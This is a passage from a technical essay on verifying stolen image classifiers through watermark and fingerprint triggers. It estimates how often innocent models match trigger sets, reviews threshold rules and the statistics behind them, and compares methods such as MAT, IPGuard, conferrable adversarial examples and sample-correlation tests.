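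| Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Shape and texture in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, restricted to small local features | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

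Changing the training data lowered consistency more than switching to VGG-16 did on all five kinds of image, though only slightly more on silhouettes. The conflicting images in the last column are the most like the horse with a dog's colouring. Two different architectures trained on ordinary photographs failed on many of the same conflicting images, and their failures overlapped much more than those of two identical architectures trained on different data.

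Part of the difference may arise because kappa cannot reach 1 when two models differ in accuracy. A model that is 90% accurate and one that is 60% accurate must disagree on at least 30% of the images, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.29. The network trained on stylised pictures probably classified such pictures far better than the ordinary one, which would help explain the kappa of 0.09. *Partial success* reports that the pattern also holds for networks not in the table.

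Very large training sets can weaken the overlap too. Most of the 52 models in the same study made similar errors on sketches, whatever their architecture or training method. But some models trained on hundreds of millions of images, including CLIP, made errors more like those of people than those of the standard models. An independently trained model of that sort would probably share fewer errors with a source model trained only on ImageNet than a standard model would.

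### Why the same images go wrong

The simplest cause of shared mistakes is a wrong label in the dataset. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", every classifier that answers "cat" is marked wrong. Meding and colleagues cite an audit that found label errors in about 6% of ImageNet's test images, but they found that these errors accounted for only a small part of the images that all networks got wrong.

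Wrong labels are more of a problem for a hard-sample watermark, because the owner picks the images that are hardest for the model. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that label errors are more common among the vision benchmark images that models fail. MAT could easily select the misfiled cat, since the unmarked model may still score "cat" above the official label. It would then assign "cat" as the supposedly odd answer, even though any good classifier would give that answer. An owner can avoid this by looking at the chosen images before training on them.

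Images with several objects or an unusual view also account for some of the overlap. Meding and colleagues asked eight people to describe 300 test images: 100 that all networks got right, 100 that all got wrong and 100 in between. The networks were on average 64% accurate on images with a clear main object and 37% accurate on images without one. Accuracy was 61% when the object was presented normally and 34% when it was presented very oddly. Removing images with known label errors did not change these trends. But no single factor explained which images were hard, and Meding and colleagues say that an explanation is still missing.

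In medicine, an image may not contain enough information for a reliable answer. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that every model in its comparison misclassified the same 823 skin images. If the errors were random, the models would have shared between zero and about three. The study points to ambiguity in the images as a cause, but also lists shared training data and similar architectures as possible causes.

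Networks may also make the same mistakes because they learn the same features. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained twenty ResNet-18s on random selections of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the features they learned. Features that appeared in more images were learned by more of the networks. Pairs of networks with many features in common also tended to share more errors. Images that the networks classified with low confidence tended to contain many features, including rare ones that only some networks had learned.

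*Partial success* suggests a related hypothesis, that networks of different designs learn the same shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in a particular collection but aren't essential to the object. If colouring usually identifies a dog in the training photographs, the networks can all learn to rely on it and all fail on the dog-coloured horse. This would explain why mistakes change little with a new architecture but a lot with a new kind of training data. The hypothesis also predicts that BagNet-9, which can use only small local features, should have less in common with a ResNet-50 than a flexible vision transformer has. That was true on all five kinds of image, but the scores on the conflicting images were close (0.48 and 0.44), and *Partial success* acknowledges that the hypothesis may be wrong.

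Shortcuts are the explanation that best fits the evidence on training data, while wrong labels and crowded images explain why even very dissimilar models misclassify some of the same photographs. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that classifiers still made similar judgements after training with different sets of labels, so shared labelling mistakes cannot fully explain the similarity.

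### Agreeing on the wrong label

Error consistency, measured by kappa, does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives. If the owner's model labels a horse as a dog and the suspect model labels it as a deer, kappa rises because both are wrong, but the suspect has not matched the trigger.

In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) compare models' errors to wrong answers on a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may have little in common, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be ambiguous. Their measure, misclassification agreement, applies the kappa formula only to the images that both models get wrong. Observed agreement is then the share of those images to which both models give the same wrong label, and expected agreement is the share that would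 match by chance, given how often each model uses each label. They found many pairs of models with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images where both models did badly, and other pairs with the reverse. High error consistency is therefore not enough to predict a high match rate.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained networks from different random starting weights on half of the CIFAR-10 training set. Two ResNets gave the same wrong label on 10.5% of ordinary test images and different wrong labels on 8.1%, so when both were wrong, they agreed 56% of the time. For VGG networks the figure was 60%. If the networks picked at random among the nine wrong labels, they would agree 11% of the time.

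To predict matches, we also need to know how often the second model gets the image right. Jiang and colleagues study a regularity that helps here: for networks that differ only in their random seed, the chance that two of them give the same label is about equal to their accuracy. Let $e$ be the error rate, $b$ the share of images that both get wrong and $m$ the share on which both give the same wrong label. The two are both right on $1 - 2e + b$ of the images, so

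$$(1 - 2e + b) + m = 1 - e \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = e - b$$

Since $m$ cannot exceed $b$, it cannot exceed $e/2$ either. If the regularity holds, such a network gives the same wrong label as another network on at most half of the other's errors.

For Hepburn and colleagues' ResNets, $m$ is 0.105 and $b$ is 0.186, which implies an error rate of about 29%. One network would then repeat about 36% of the other's exact errors. This estimate is rough, because the regularity is approximate and Jiang and colleagues construct data for which it fails. If an owner recorded 100 of the source model's ordinary mistakes as a fingerprint, an independently trained model of this kind might match about 36 of them, compared with about 3 if the two models' errors were unrelated.

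Innocent matches could be more or less common with a MAT trigger set than in these studies. The owner selects images with an unusually strong rival label, which should make matches more common. But the triggers come from the owner's training set, whereas all these studies measured errors on images that the networks had not trained on. A developer who used the same photographs will have trained a model to give the correct labels, which should make matches rarer. The owner would have to run reference models on the triggers to find out which effect is stronger.

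Models with a common origin may be more alike than models trained from scratch. Hepburn and colleagues also tested blends, each made by averaging the weights of two networks that had the same starting weights. When two ResNet blends were both wrong, they gave the same label 81% of the time. Blends naturally resemble one another, so this figure does not apply directly to separate products, but it suggests that an owner should be careful about accusing a competitor who has fine-tuned the same public model.

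### Recent vision models

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the older findings, though little of it compares independently trained models directly. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images for models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Newer models still make different mistakes from humans, but these kappas don't measure how much the models' mistakes overlap with one another. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses misclassification agreement alongside kappa, because kappa treats all joint errors alike.

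Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, also make predictable errors. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) gives the example of mistaking a song sparrow for a fox sparrow. It reports that on tasks with many similar classes, a model's 100 most common confusions on one set of images accounted for 45.5% of its mistakes on another set. This result is about repetition within one model, but if different models favour the same confusions, that would help explain why they often agree on the wrong label.

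A model does not always repeat its errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, three times each on a puzzle that involved tracing paths and reporting a sequence of eight colours. Agreement between runs of the same model (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases. Random guessing would almost never produce the same sequence twice, so these errors are systematic. But if a service's answers vary from run to run, even an exact copy of the owner's model can fail to give some of the expected answers.

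## How often does an innocent model match, and where should the threshold lie?

Li and colleagues compared each MAT copy with an unmarked reference model but did not report how many triggers the reference model matched. Without that number, a reader can't tell how much of a copy's 74% match rate is evidence of copying. A reader can, however, estimate the number from the published p-values.

### Working back from the p-values

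The comparison is a two-sample t-test, which divides the difference between two match rates by the scatter one would expect in that difference. If the suspect model matches a share $s$ of the triggers, the reference model matches a share $r$, and there are $n$ triggers, then

$$t = \frac{s - r}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s) + r(1-r)}{n-1}}}$$

With 100 triggers, a p-value of $10^{-11}$ corresponds to a $t$ of about 7.2, and $10^{-4}$ to about 4.0. On CIFAR-10, the soft-label copy matched 74% of the triggers with a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. Trying $r = 0.28$ gives

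$$t = \frac{0.74 - 0.28}{\sqrt{(0.192 + 0.202)/99}} = \frac{0.46}{0.063} = 7.3$$

and $r = 0.29$ gives 7.1, so the reference model matched about 28 or 29 triggers. The hard-label copy matched 56% with a p-value of about $10^{-4}$. Here $r = 0.29$ gives 0.27/0.068, or 4.0, which is almost the same answer from a different copy.

These estimates come from rounded p-values. If the true p-values were ten times larger or smaller, the first estimate would lie between 26 and 30 and the second between 26 and 33. We can also check the estimates against the results for MAT without its feature term, where the copies matched 52% and 37%, with p-values of about $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-1}$. A reference model with 28 matches would give p-values of $7 \times 10^{-12}$, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and 0.18 for the four copies, all within a factor of five of the published ones.

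The same calculation works for the other experiments. Each cell for a copy shows its match rate and p-value.

| Data and network | Soft-label copy | Hard-label copy | Estimated matches by the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74%, $10^{-11}$ | 56%, $10^{-4}$ | 28–29 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 68%, $10^{-10}$ | 49%, $10^{-4}$ | 23–24 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 58%, $10^{-7}$ | 47%, $10^{-4}$ | 21–22 |
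| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77%, $10^{-20}$ | 9%, $10^{-1}$ | about 17 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82%, $10^{-7}$ | 6%, $10^{-1}$ | about 47 |

The CIFAR-100 estimate is fairly solid, because the soft-label copy made without the feature term (62%, $10^{-11}$) also gives 17. The ImageNet estimate is less certain. If the reference model matched 47 triggers, a two-sided test would give a copy with 6 matches a tiny p-value, even though matching fewer triggers than an innocent model is not evidence of copying. The published p-value of about 0.1 fits only if the test was one-sided or if the table lists the same value for every failed test. A one-sided test would raise the estimates by about one match. A high match rate for innocent models on ImageNet is at least plausible, because with 1,000 classes many photographs have a second label nearly as good as the official one.

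An innocent CIFAR-10 model seems to match between a fifth and a third of a MAT trigger set, compared with 10% for guessing. This is a little below the previous section's rough figure of 36% for ordinary test-set mistakes. The test could not distinguish the real copy that matched 37% from an innocent model.

The innocent rate also changes how MAT compares with the margin-based watermark, which uses random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the soft-label copy matched only 46% of the margin-based triggers, against 74% for MAT, but the margin-based p-value was stronger ($10^{-14}$ against $10^{-11}$). These figures imply that the reference model matched only about 2 of the margin-based triggers, and 46 matches against 2 are better evidence than 74 against 28. MAT was slightly ahead after hard-label extraction ($10^{-4}$ against $10^{-3}$) and far ahead on CIFAR-100.

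### Measured rates for other watermarks

Some papers report innocent match rates directly. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues tested four existing watermarks on CIFAR-10 and listed the results for unmarked models beside those for copies. They made the copies with two extraction methods, each allowed 25,000 queries.

| Watermark | Unmarked models | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 17.5% | 99.7% and 99.3% |
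| Margin-based | 10.0% | 10.0% and 10.0% |
| *MEA-Defender* | 1.0% | 99.2% and 99.1% |
| Blend, from an older backdoor attack | 1.5% | 43.0% and 39.4% |

The margin-based watermark gave no evidence of copying here, because copies and innocent models matched equally often. The source model matched 100% of the triggers, so an owner who checked only that model would have thought the watermark was working. With Blend, copies matched less than half of the triggers but were easy to tell from innocent models, which almost never matched. Xiao and colleagues report that innocent models matched 6.7% to 15.4% of the triggers for their new watermark, across five tasks involving images, text and sound.

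Lukas and colleagues found that none of the papers behind the eleven schemes they tested specified how many matches should count as proof, so they had to derive the thresholds themselves. For each scheme, they generated 100 random trigger sets and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They then fitted a normal distribution to the match rates and set the threshold so that 5% of the distribution lay above it.

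The CIFAR-10 thresholds ranged from 5% for entangled watermarks to 62% for a scheme called Blackmarks, with 15% for Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures. The Blackmarks threshold is high because the scheme sorts the classes into two groups and counts a match when the answer falls in the right group, so guessing succeeds about half the time. The threshold for another scheme, Frontier-Stitching, was 53% because its expected answers are the correct labels of slightly altered images, and the unmarked source model already classified half of those images correctly.

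Some developers train their models on deliberately altered images to make them harder to fool. Lukas and colleagues point out that, with Frontier-Stitching, this also raises a model's match rate, even if its developer has never had any contact with the owner's model.

Published match rates for innocent models can differ a lot, even for a single scheme. For entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that the best-matching independent model reached 1.8%, Lukas and colleagues set their threshold at 5%, and Xiao and colleagues measured an average of 17.5% for independent models. An owner who took the threshold from either of the first two papers would have accused a typical innocent model in the third.

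### What the match rate should be compared with

The assumption behind a p-value is called the null hypothesis. In ownership tests, several different assumptions go by that name.

Random guessing is the easiest baseline for the owner to beat. Suppose a suspect model matches 27 of 100 triggers in a task with ten classes. Guessing would give 10 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so 27 is more than five standard deviations above average. The chance of guessing at least that many is about one in 800,000. But if innocent models average 25 matches, then 27 is ordinary. Even with no more scatter than independent coin flips would produce, more than a third of innocent models would match at least 27. The comparison with guessing therefore shows that the suspect isn't guessing, but not that it was stolen.

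MAT's test makes a better assumption, that the suspect behaves like one particular unmarked model. This still isn't quite right, since two innocent models can differ. If the reference model matches 28 triggers and another innocent model happens to match 42, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is low enough that the owner could claim theft by the usual 5% standard.

Xiao and colleagues instead take the presence of the watermark as the null hypothesis. If a judge applied that literally, the accused would have to disprove copying, and a weak test would favour the accuser. Suppose there are only ten triggers and copies match on 70% of them on average. If a suspect model matched on 5, the test could not reject the claim that it is a copy, because real copies would match on 5 or fewer about 15% of the time. But if innocent models match on 28% on average, about 12% of them would also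 match on 5 or more. Since the burden of proof generally lies with the owner, innocence is the more suitable null hypothesis.

We therefore need to know how often a model trained without the source model would match at least as many of these particular triggers. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) analyse the same problem for people who want to prove that a company trained on their texts or pictures, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. There, the false alarm rate is the probability that a test would flag a model the company might have trained without the disputed data. Estimating it properly would mean training such models. Zhang, Das and colleagues consider this impossible for a large commercial system, because outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training.

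Testing the one available model on many other items takes less work, but Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that it can give the wrong false alarm rate. Suppose half of all innocently trained models behave suspiciously on the disputed item, and none do so on other items. Tests on the other items would suggest a false alarm rate of zero, while the true rate is one half. Similarly, an owner may show that a suspect model seldom gives odd answers to images outside the trigger set, but this doesn't show how other innocent models respond to the triggers.

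### Drawing the labels at random

There is a way to know the false alarm rate without training any reference models. Zhang and colleagues prove that it works if the owner picks the secret at random from a list of alternatives. Their example is a publisher who adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The owner later ranks all the possible numbers by how familiar the model seems to find them. If the model had no access to the chosen number, the chance that this number ranks among the top $k$ of $|\mathcal{X}|$ alternatives is at most

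$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

The argument makes no assumptions about how the model was trained. The randomness comes entirely from the owner's draw.

The same reasoning applies to trigger labels. Suppose the owner draws each image's label at random from the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10. An innocent model's answer doesn't depend on the draw, so it matches the drawn label with probability at most 1/9. Because the owner draws separately for each image, the matches are also independent trials, even if all innocent models make the same mistakes. This is why Adi and colleagues could make a clean argument with random labels. MAT loses this guarantee because of how it chooses its labels.

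One of Li and colleagues' ablations combined hard images with random wrong labels. The soft-label copy matched only 32%, compared with 74% for MAT, but an innocent model would have about a two in 100 million chance of reaching 32 matches, whatever its training data. On CIFAR-100, the copy matched 15%. An innocent model would average at most about one match in 100, and its chance of matching 15% is around $10^{-13}$. These results suggest that the ablation deserves more attention than the paper gave it. However, the paper gives no hard-label results for this combination, which also lowered the source model's accuracy from 87.9% to 85.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.2% to 57.4% on CIFAR-100. The probabilities also hold only if the labels were really drawn at random, which a judge would have to verify.

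### A hundred triggers are not a hundred trials

When the owner chooses the labels by plausibility, the statistics depend on how innocent models behave. The t-test treats the 100 triggers as independent trials with the same chance of success. In practice, the chance varies between triggers, and whether they are independent depends on what the judge knows about the suspect's training.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained the same kind of CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs. The measured figure was 21.83%. Across the whole test set, only five pairs of images departed from independence by more than two percentage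 points.

For a fixed training recipe, then, the triggers behave like a hundred coins with different biases. If an innocent model matches trigger $i$ with probability $q_i$, the variance of its total number of matches is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i (1 - q_i)$$

This variance is never more than it would be if every trigger had the same probability of matching, with the average unchanged. With 100 triggers, if every $q_i$ is 0.25, the average is 25 matches and the standard deviation is 4.3. If half of the triggers have a probability of 0.5 and the rest never match, the average is still 25, but the standard deviation is 3.5. Jordan measured whether answers were right, not which wrong label the network gave, so applying the result to matches is an extrapolation, but probably a mild one.

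However, a judge doesn't know the suspect's training recipe, and a different recipe can raise or lower many of the match probabilities together. Suppose innocent developers use two recipes equally often, and their models average 15 matches with the first and 35 with the second. Across all innocent models, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is about 11. A suspect with 46 matches is almost five standard deviations above the average if the judge assumes that every sample matches independently with the same probability, but only about two if the judge allows for both recipes.

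Jordan also found that independence can fail even with a fixed recipe. After short training, the networks' accuracies varied much more than the coin model predicts. The standard deviation was 0.56 percentage points after four passes through the data, compared with a predicted 0.22, but it almost matched the prediction after 64 passes. The coin model also failed when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. This may matter for trigger sets, because an innocent developer may well have trained on photographs unlike the owner's.

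Adding triggers reduces the scatter from individual images but not the differences between training recipes. The owner has to train more models to learn about those differences.

### How many reference models are enough?

The simplest use of reference models is to rank them. Suppose the suspect is innocent and its developer trained it in the same way as $m$ reference models. Any of the $m+1$ models is then equally likely to have the highest match rate, so, leaving ties aside, the suspect comes first with probability

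$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

The smallest p-value this argument can support is 0.05 with 19 reference models, 0.01 with 99, and 0.001 with 999. MAT's tests used one reference model per comparison, so the smallest p-value it can support for them is 0.5. The published $10^{-11}$ comes from counting triggers as trials, and it measures how clearly the copy differs from that one reference model.

Smaller p-values require an assumption about the shape of the distribution, such as the normal curve that Lukas and colleagues fitted. Their procedure produced 3,000 match rates on CIFAR-10, but these came from only 30 models, and ranking a suspect model against 30 others would support a p-value of about 0.03. They also averaged over random trigger sets, which is sensible for comparing schemes. But an owner presents one particular trigger set in court, and some sets are easier to match than others, so the judge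 needs the distribution for that set.

A score of 74 matches can still be useful evidence. If 30 varied reference models all scored between 20 and 35, most people would find 74 convincing without an exact p-value, but not 37.

Training time depends on the task. Liu and colleagues needed 18 minutes to train an independent CIFAR-10 model on a single graphics processor, so training 99 of them would take about 30 hours. Lukas and colleagues needed about 100 hours for an ImageNet model on an older processor, so training 99 of those on one such processor would take more than a year.

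The ranking argument also requires the reference models to resemble the suspect in the ways that affect the result. Changes in training data can alter a model's mistakes more than changes in architecture, so similar training data is the first priority. The reference models in MAT's tests had never seen the triggers. An innocent model trained on the full public CIFAR-10 collection, which includes the triggers with their correct labels, would probably match fewer than 28.

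This can lead an honest owner to accuse an innocent developer. Suppose all the reference models were trained on the full collection, none matched more than 5 triggers, and the owner set the threshold at 5. Another developer, who gathered similar photographs independently, then releases a model that matches 28 and appears to be stolen. To avoid this mistake, the owner needs reference models for each plausible way the suspect model was trained, including one trained on the triggers, one trained on similar photographs and one fine-tuned from whatever public model the suspect may have started with. If one kind of training gives much higher match rates than the others, the owner should set the threshold high enough to clear innocent models trained that way, unless the owner can rule out that the suspect was. The suspect's developer could help by disclosing the training data, but may have good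 commercial reasons not to.

### From a false alarm rate to the chance of theft

The probability that an accused developer is innocent depends on how common copies are among the models tested as well as on the false alarm rate, so even a well-founded false alarm rate does not give that probability on its own.

Suppose an owner tests 200 competing services, of which 20 are copies. The threshold catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of innocent models. The owner then finds 18 copies and also flags 9 of the 180 innocent services. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged service is a copy:

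$$P(\text{copy} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{2}{3}$$

One accusation in three would be false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% while still catching 90% of the copies would raise the probability that an accused model is a copy to 91%. By the ranking argument, showing a 1% rate takes at least 99 reference models instead of 19.

The 10% starting figure is invented, and the two sides in a real dispute would argue about it. An owner with records of millions of queries from the rival's accounts starts from a much higher figure than one who tests every service on the market.

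### Three rules for setting the threshold

Liu and colleagues describe three ways for a judge to choose the threshold. Under the independent rule, the judge trains several independent models and uses the highest match rate among them. Under the extracted rule, the judge makes several copies of a source model and uses the lowest match rate among those. The mixed rule averages the match rates of both groups.

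Researchers have calculated the thresholds for several schemes on CIFAR-10. These include a watermark by Adi and colleagues that uses abstract pictures, and a fingerprint by Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum that uses images altered so that copies misclassify them but independent models don't.

| Rule | Abstract pictures | Fingerprint | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 28% | The accuser |
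| Mixed | 29% | 57.5% | Neither side consistently |
| Extracted | 48% | 87% | The suspect |

A model that matched 40% of the abstract pictures would be judged stolen under the first two rules and innocent under the third. A 40% match on the fingerprint would be judged theft only under the independent rule.

The independent rule makes it hard for thieves to escape, but its false alarm rate depends on the number of reference models. With $m$ reference models, a new innocent model has a $1/(m+1)$ chance of scoring higher than all of them. The extracted rule protects innocent developers when copies match well, but a thief can get below the threshold by altering a copy slightly. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed rule the most sensible in practice.

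They made unusually faithful copies by fine-tuning the source model on its own answers. If copies trained from random weights scored as low on the abstract pictures as Li and colleagues' copies did on random photographs with random labels (0% and 4%), they would fall below even the 10% threshold and be wrongly judged independent.

The extracted rule can also flag innocent models. For the entangled watermark on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the highest match rate among independent models was 3.7%, and the lowest among copies was 2.0%. The extracted rule then gives the lowest of the three thresholds, and at least one innocent model exceeds it. MAT on CIFAR-100 would have the same problem if the judge included the hard-label copy with 9 matches, since the reference model had about 17. The judge could avoid this by excluding copies too inaccurate to be worth stealing. For another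 scheme on CelebA, where the task has only two labels, the thresholds were 55%, 55.5% and 56%. The choice of rule hardly mattered because the test barely separated copies from innocent models.

Liu and colleagues also require the judge to fix one threshold for all claims before receiving any of them. To set it, the judge would train a source model, build a trigger set by the chosen scheme and measure the match rates on that set. This keeps the judge from adjusting the threshold to suit one party. A single threshold works less well for hard samples, which innocent models seem to match at rates from about 17% on CIFAR-100 to perhaps 47% on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues likewise found that owners need thresholds specific to the model and dataset. It would be fairer to fix the procedure in advance, including the acceptable false alarm rate and the kinds of reference model, and to calculate the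 threshold from the actual trigger set in each case.

Of the three rules, only the independent one lets us estimate how often innocent developers will be accused, and only if the reference models are numerous and varied enough. The mixed threshold rises when copies match better, even though the match rate of innocent models hasn't changed. It seems better to set the threshold from innocent models alone, then use copies to estimate how many thieves it would catch.

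For MAT on CIFAR-10, suppose that innocent models average 28 matches and vary only as independent trials would, with a standard deviation of 4.5. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would be about 42, and would catch both the copy with 74 matches and the hard-label copy with 56. If differences in training recipe added a further standard deviation of about 9 matches, the total standard deviation would be about 10 and the threshold would rise to 58, which would miss the hard-label copy. Li and colleagues used only one reference model, so we can't tell from their results which assumption is closer to the truth.

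## Which tests separate copies from independent models better?

On CIFAR-10, a MAT threshold high enough to protect innocent developers may also miss a hard-label copy. A better test would widen the gap between the scores of copies and those of independent models. Researchers have tried to do this by selecting the test images more carefully, comparing how a model's answers relate to one another, and using inputs that ordinary training does not cover.

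### Images placed near the boundary

The older fingerprint that had an AUC of 0.81 against extracted copies comes from *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019). It is based on the idea that two classifiers can agree on almost every photograph and still have different boundaries between classes. The owner therefore generates images close to the source model's boundaries and records how the model classifies them.

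To make one, the owner picks two classes $i$ and $j$, starts from an image that the source model assigns to class $i$, and changes the pixels step by step to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\big) + \max\big(0,\; \max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\big)$$

where $Z_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$. The first term reaches zero when class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$, and the second when no other class scores higher than $i$. If the starting photograph really belongs to class $i$, the result is an artificial hard sample with a logit margin of about $k$. A larger $k$ helps the answer survive changes to the model, but it also makes an innocent model more likely to give the same answer.

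Cao and colleagues used 100 such images and scored suspects by match rate. Their CIFAR-10 experiment included 80 innocent models, 50 of which had the same architecture and training data as the source model. These 50 were a good choice because models that different developers train on the same public photographs are easy to confuse. They report that the test separated the innocent models from the copies. However, all the copies were fine-tuned, partly retrained or pruned versions of the source model, so the experiment did not cover copies made by extraction.

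They also pointed out a weakness of the AUC. If every copy matches 51% of the images and every independent model matches 50%, the AUC is a perfect 1, even though the next independent model could easily match 52%. Their alternative measures how many copies and how many independent models the test correctly identifies as the threshold rises. It gives a perfect score only if the test makes no errors at any threshold, so a gap this narrow would not get one.

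### Noise that affects only copies

*Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) presents a fingerprint for identifying extracted copies of a model. An adversarial example is an image with faint noise that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Some adversarial examples fool many models trained for the same task, so they are poor evidence of copying. The fingerprint uses "conferrable" examples, which fool the source model and its copies but not independent models.

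The owner first trains 18 copies on the source model's answers and 18 reference models on the true labels. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, let $T_{\text{copies}}$ and $T_{\text{ref}}$ be the shares of the two groups that answer $t$. The image's score is

$$\text{Confer}(x, t) = T_{\text{copies}}(x, t)\,\big(1 - T_{\text{ref}}(x, t)\big)$$

If 17 of 18 copies and 3 of 18 reference models label a picture a dog, the score is 17/18 × 15/18, or 0.79. The owner adjusts the noise to raise this score and keeps only images that reach 0.95. With groups of this size, an image passes only if all the copies and none of the reference models give the label, because one exception lowers the score to 0.94.

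The fingerprint had an AUC of 1.0 on ten copies and reference models that were not used in the search, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. Extraction had almost erased the IPGuard fingerprint. Copies matched it 18% of the time, and reference models matched it 16% of the time.

But independently trained models also often matched the conferrable examples. With the weakest noise, new copies matched 85% of them and new reference models matched 42%. With the strongest noise, the rates were 98% and 75%. Conferrability scores were nearly perfect on the models used in the search, but on new models they averaged 0.49 with the weakest noise and 0.24 with the strongest. The search had apparently found noise suited to those 18 reference models, and Lukas and colleagues suggest that using more would help. For these CIFAR-10 fingerprints, they set thresholds between 63% and 87%, depending on the strength of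 the noise.

They give two reasons for the high match rates among independent models. The search often turned cats into dogs or cars into trucks, and an independent model that misclassifies a cat is also likely to label it a dog. Reference models trained on the owner's dataset, CIFAR-10, also matched far more often than those trained on CINIC, a larger dataset with the same classes. An owner who calibrated the test on CINIC models would therefore set the threshold too low for a competitor who trained on CIFAR-10.

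A thief can defeat the fingerprint through adversarial training, which adds worst-case noise to the training images and teaches the network to keep its answer despite the noise. Copies trained this way from scratch were as accurate as the source model but matched only 15% of the examples, at a noise level where ordinary, independently trained reference models matched more than half. The test would therefore have rated these copies as less likely to be stolen than the independent models.

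### What filtering can remove

Guan and colleagues suggest dropping images that independent models get wrong. This is simpler, because the owner selects among existing photographs and adds no noise. How much it helps depends on why independent models match the owner's model.

Suppose an innocent model has an even chance of matching each of 50 triggers and never matches another 50, so it matches 25% of the 100 on average. The owner trains one reference model and discards the triggers it matches. About 75 remain, and a new innocent model of the same kind would match 17% of them on average. After filtering with five reference models, about 52 triggers remain, and a new innocent model would match 1.5% of them.

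If the innocent model instead has a 25% chance of matching each trigger, filtering with five reference models would leave only about 24 of the 100 triggers, and a new innocent model would still match about 25% of those. Filtering removes images that reliably confuse innocent models, but it can't remove matches caused by randomness in training.

Real trigger sets probably lie between these extremes. Meding and colleagues found many ImageNet images that all their networks got wrong, which suggests that filtering could remove many of the matches from independent models. MAT has no such step, but adding one seems an obvious experiment. The owner would have to check that copies still match the remaining triggers, since the most confusing images may be the ones that copies match best. The owner would also need new reference models to set the threshold, because filtering removes every trigger that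 the original ones match.

### Comparing relations between answers

Guan and colleagues also changed how the test compares answers. Their method, SAC (for "sample correlation"), checks whether images that get similar outputs from one model also get similar outputs from the other. SAC-w runs this comparison on hard samples, meaning images that the source model and the owner's own copies all misclassify.

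Let $o_i$ be the list of probabilities that a model gives for image $i$. The similarity of its answers to images $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot o_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert\, \lVert o_j \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the model divides its probability among the classes in the same way for both images, and 0 means that it considers entirely different classes. With $n$ images, these values form an $n \times n$ table, the correlation matrix. The judge computes one matrix for each model and averages the absolute differences:

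$$\text{Distance} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| C_{ij}^{\text{suspect}} - C_{ij}^{\text{source}} \right|$$

The judge declares the suspect model a copy if the distance is at most some threshold $d$.

In this example, the source model misclassifies three photographs of horses. The table gives each model's probabilities for dog, horse and deer, in that order.

| Photograph | Source model | Copy | Independent model |
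|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.45, 0.55, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| B | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 |
| C | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 |

The copy and the independent model each give the source model's top answer on two of the three photographs, so a match rate can't separate them. The cosines for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 0.98, 0.22 and 0.16 for the source model, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.16 for the copy, and 0.64, 0.22 and 0.39 for the independent model. Each matrix contains every pair twice and has three diagonal entries of 1. The mean absolute difference from the source model's matrix, over all nine entries, is about 0.04 for the copy and 0.13 for the independent model.

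The improvement in this example comes from using probabilities. The copy narrowly missed the expected answer on photograph A, while the independent model was far from it on photograph B. Comparing the probabilities directly would also have shown this difference.

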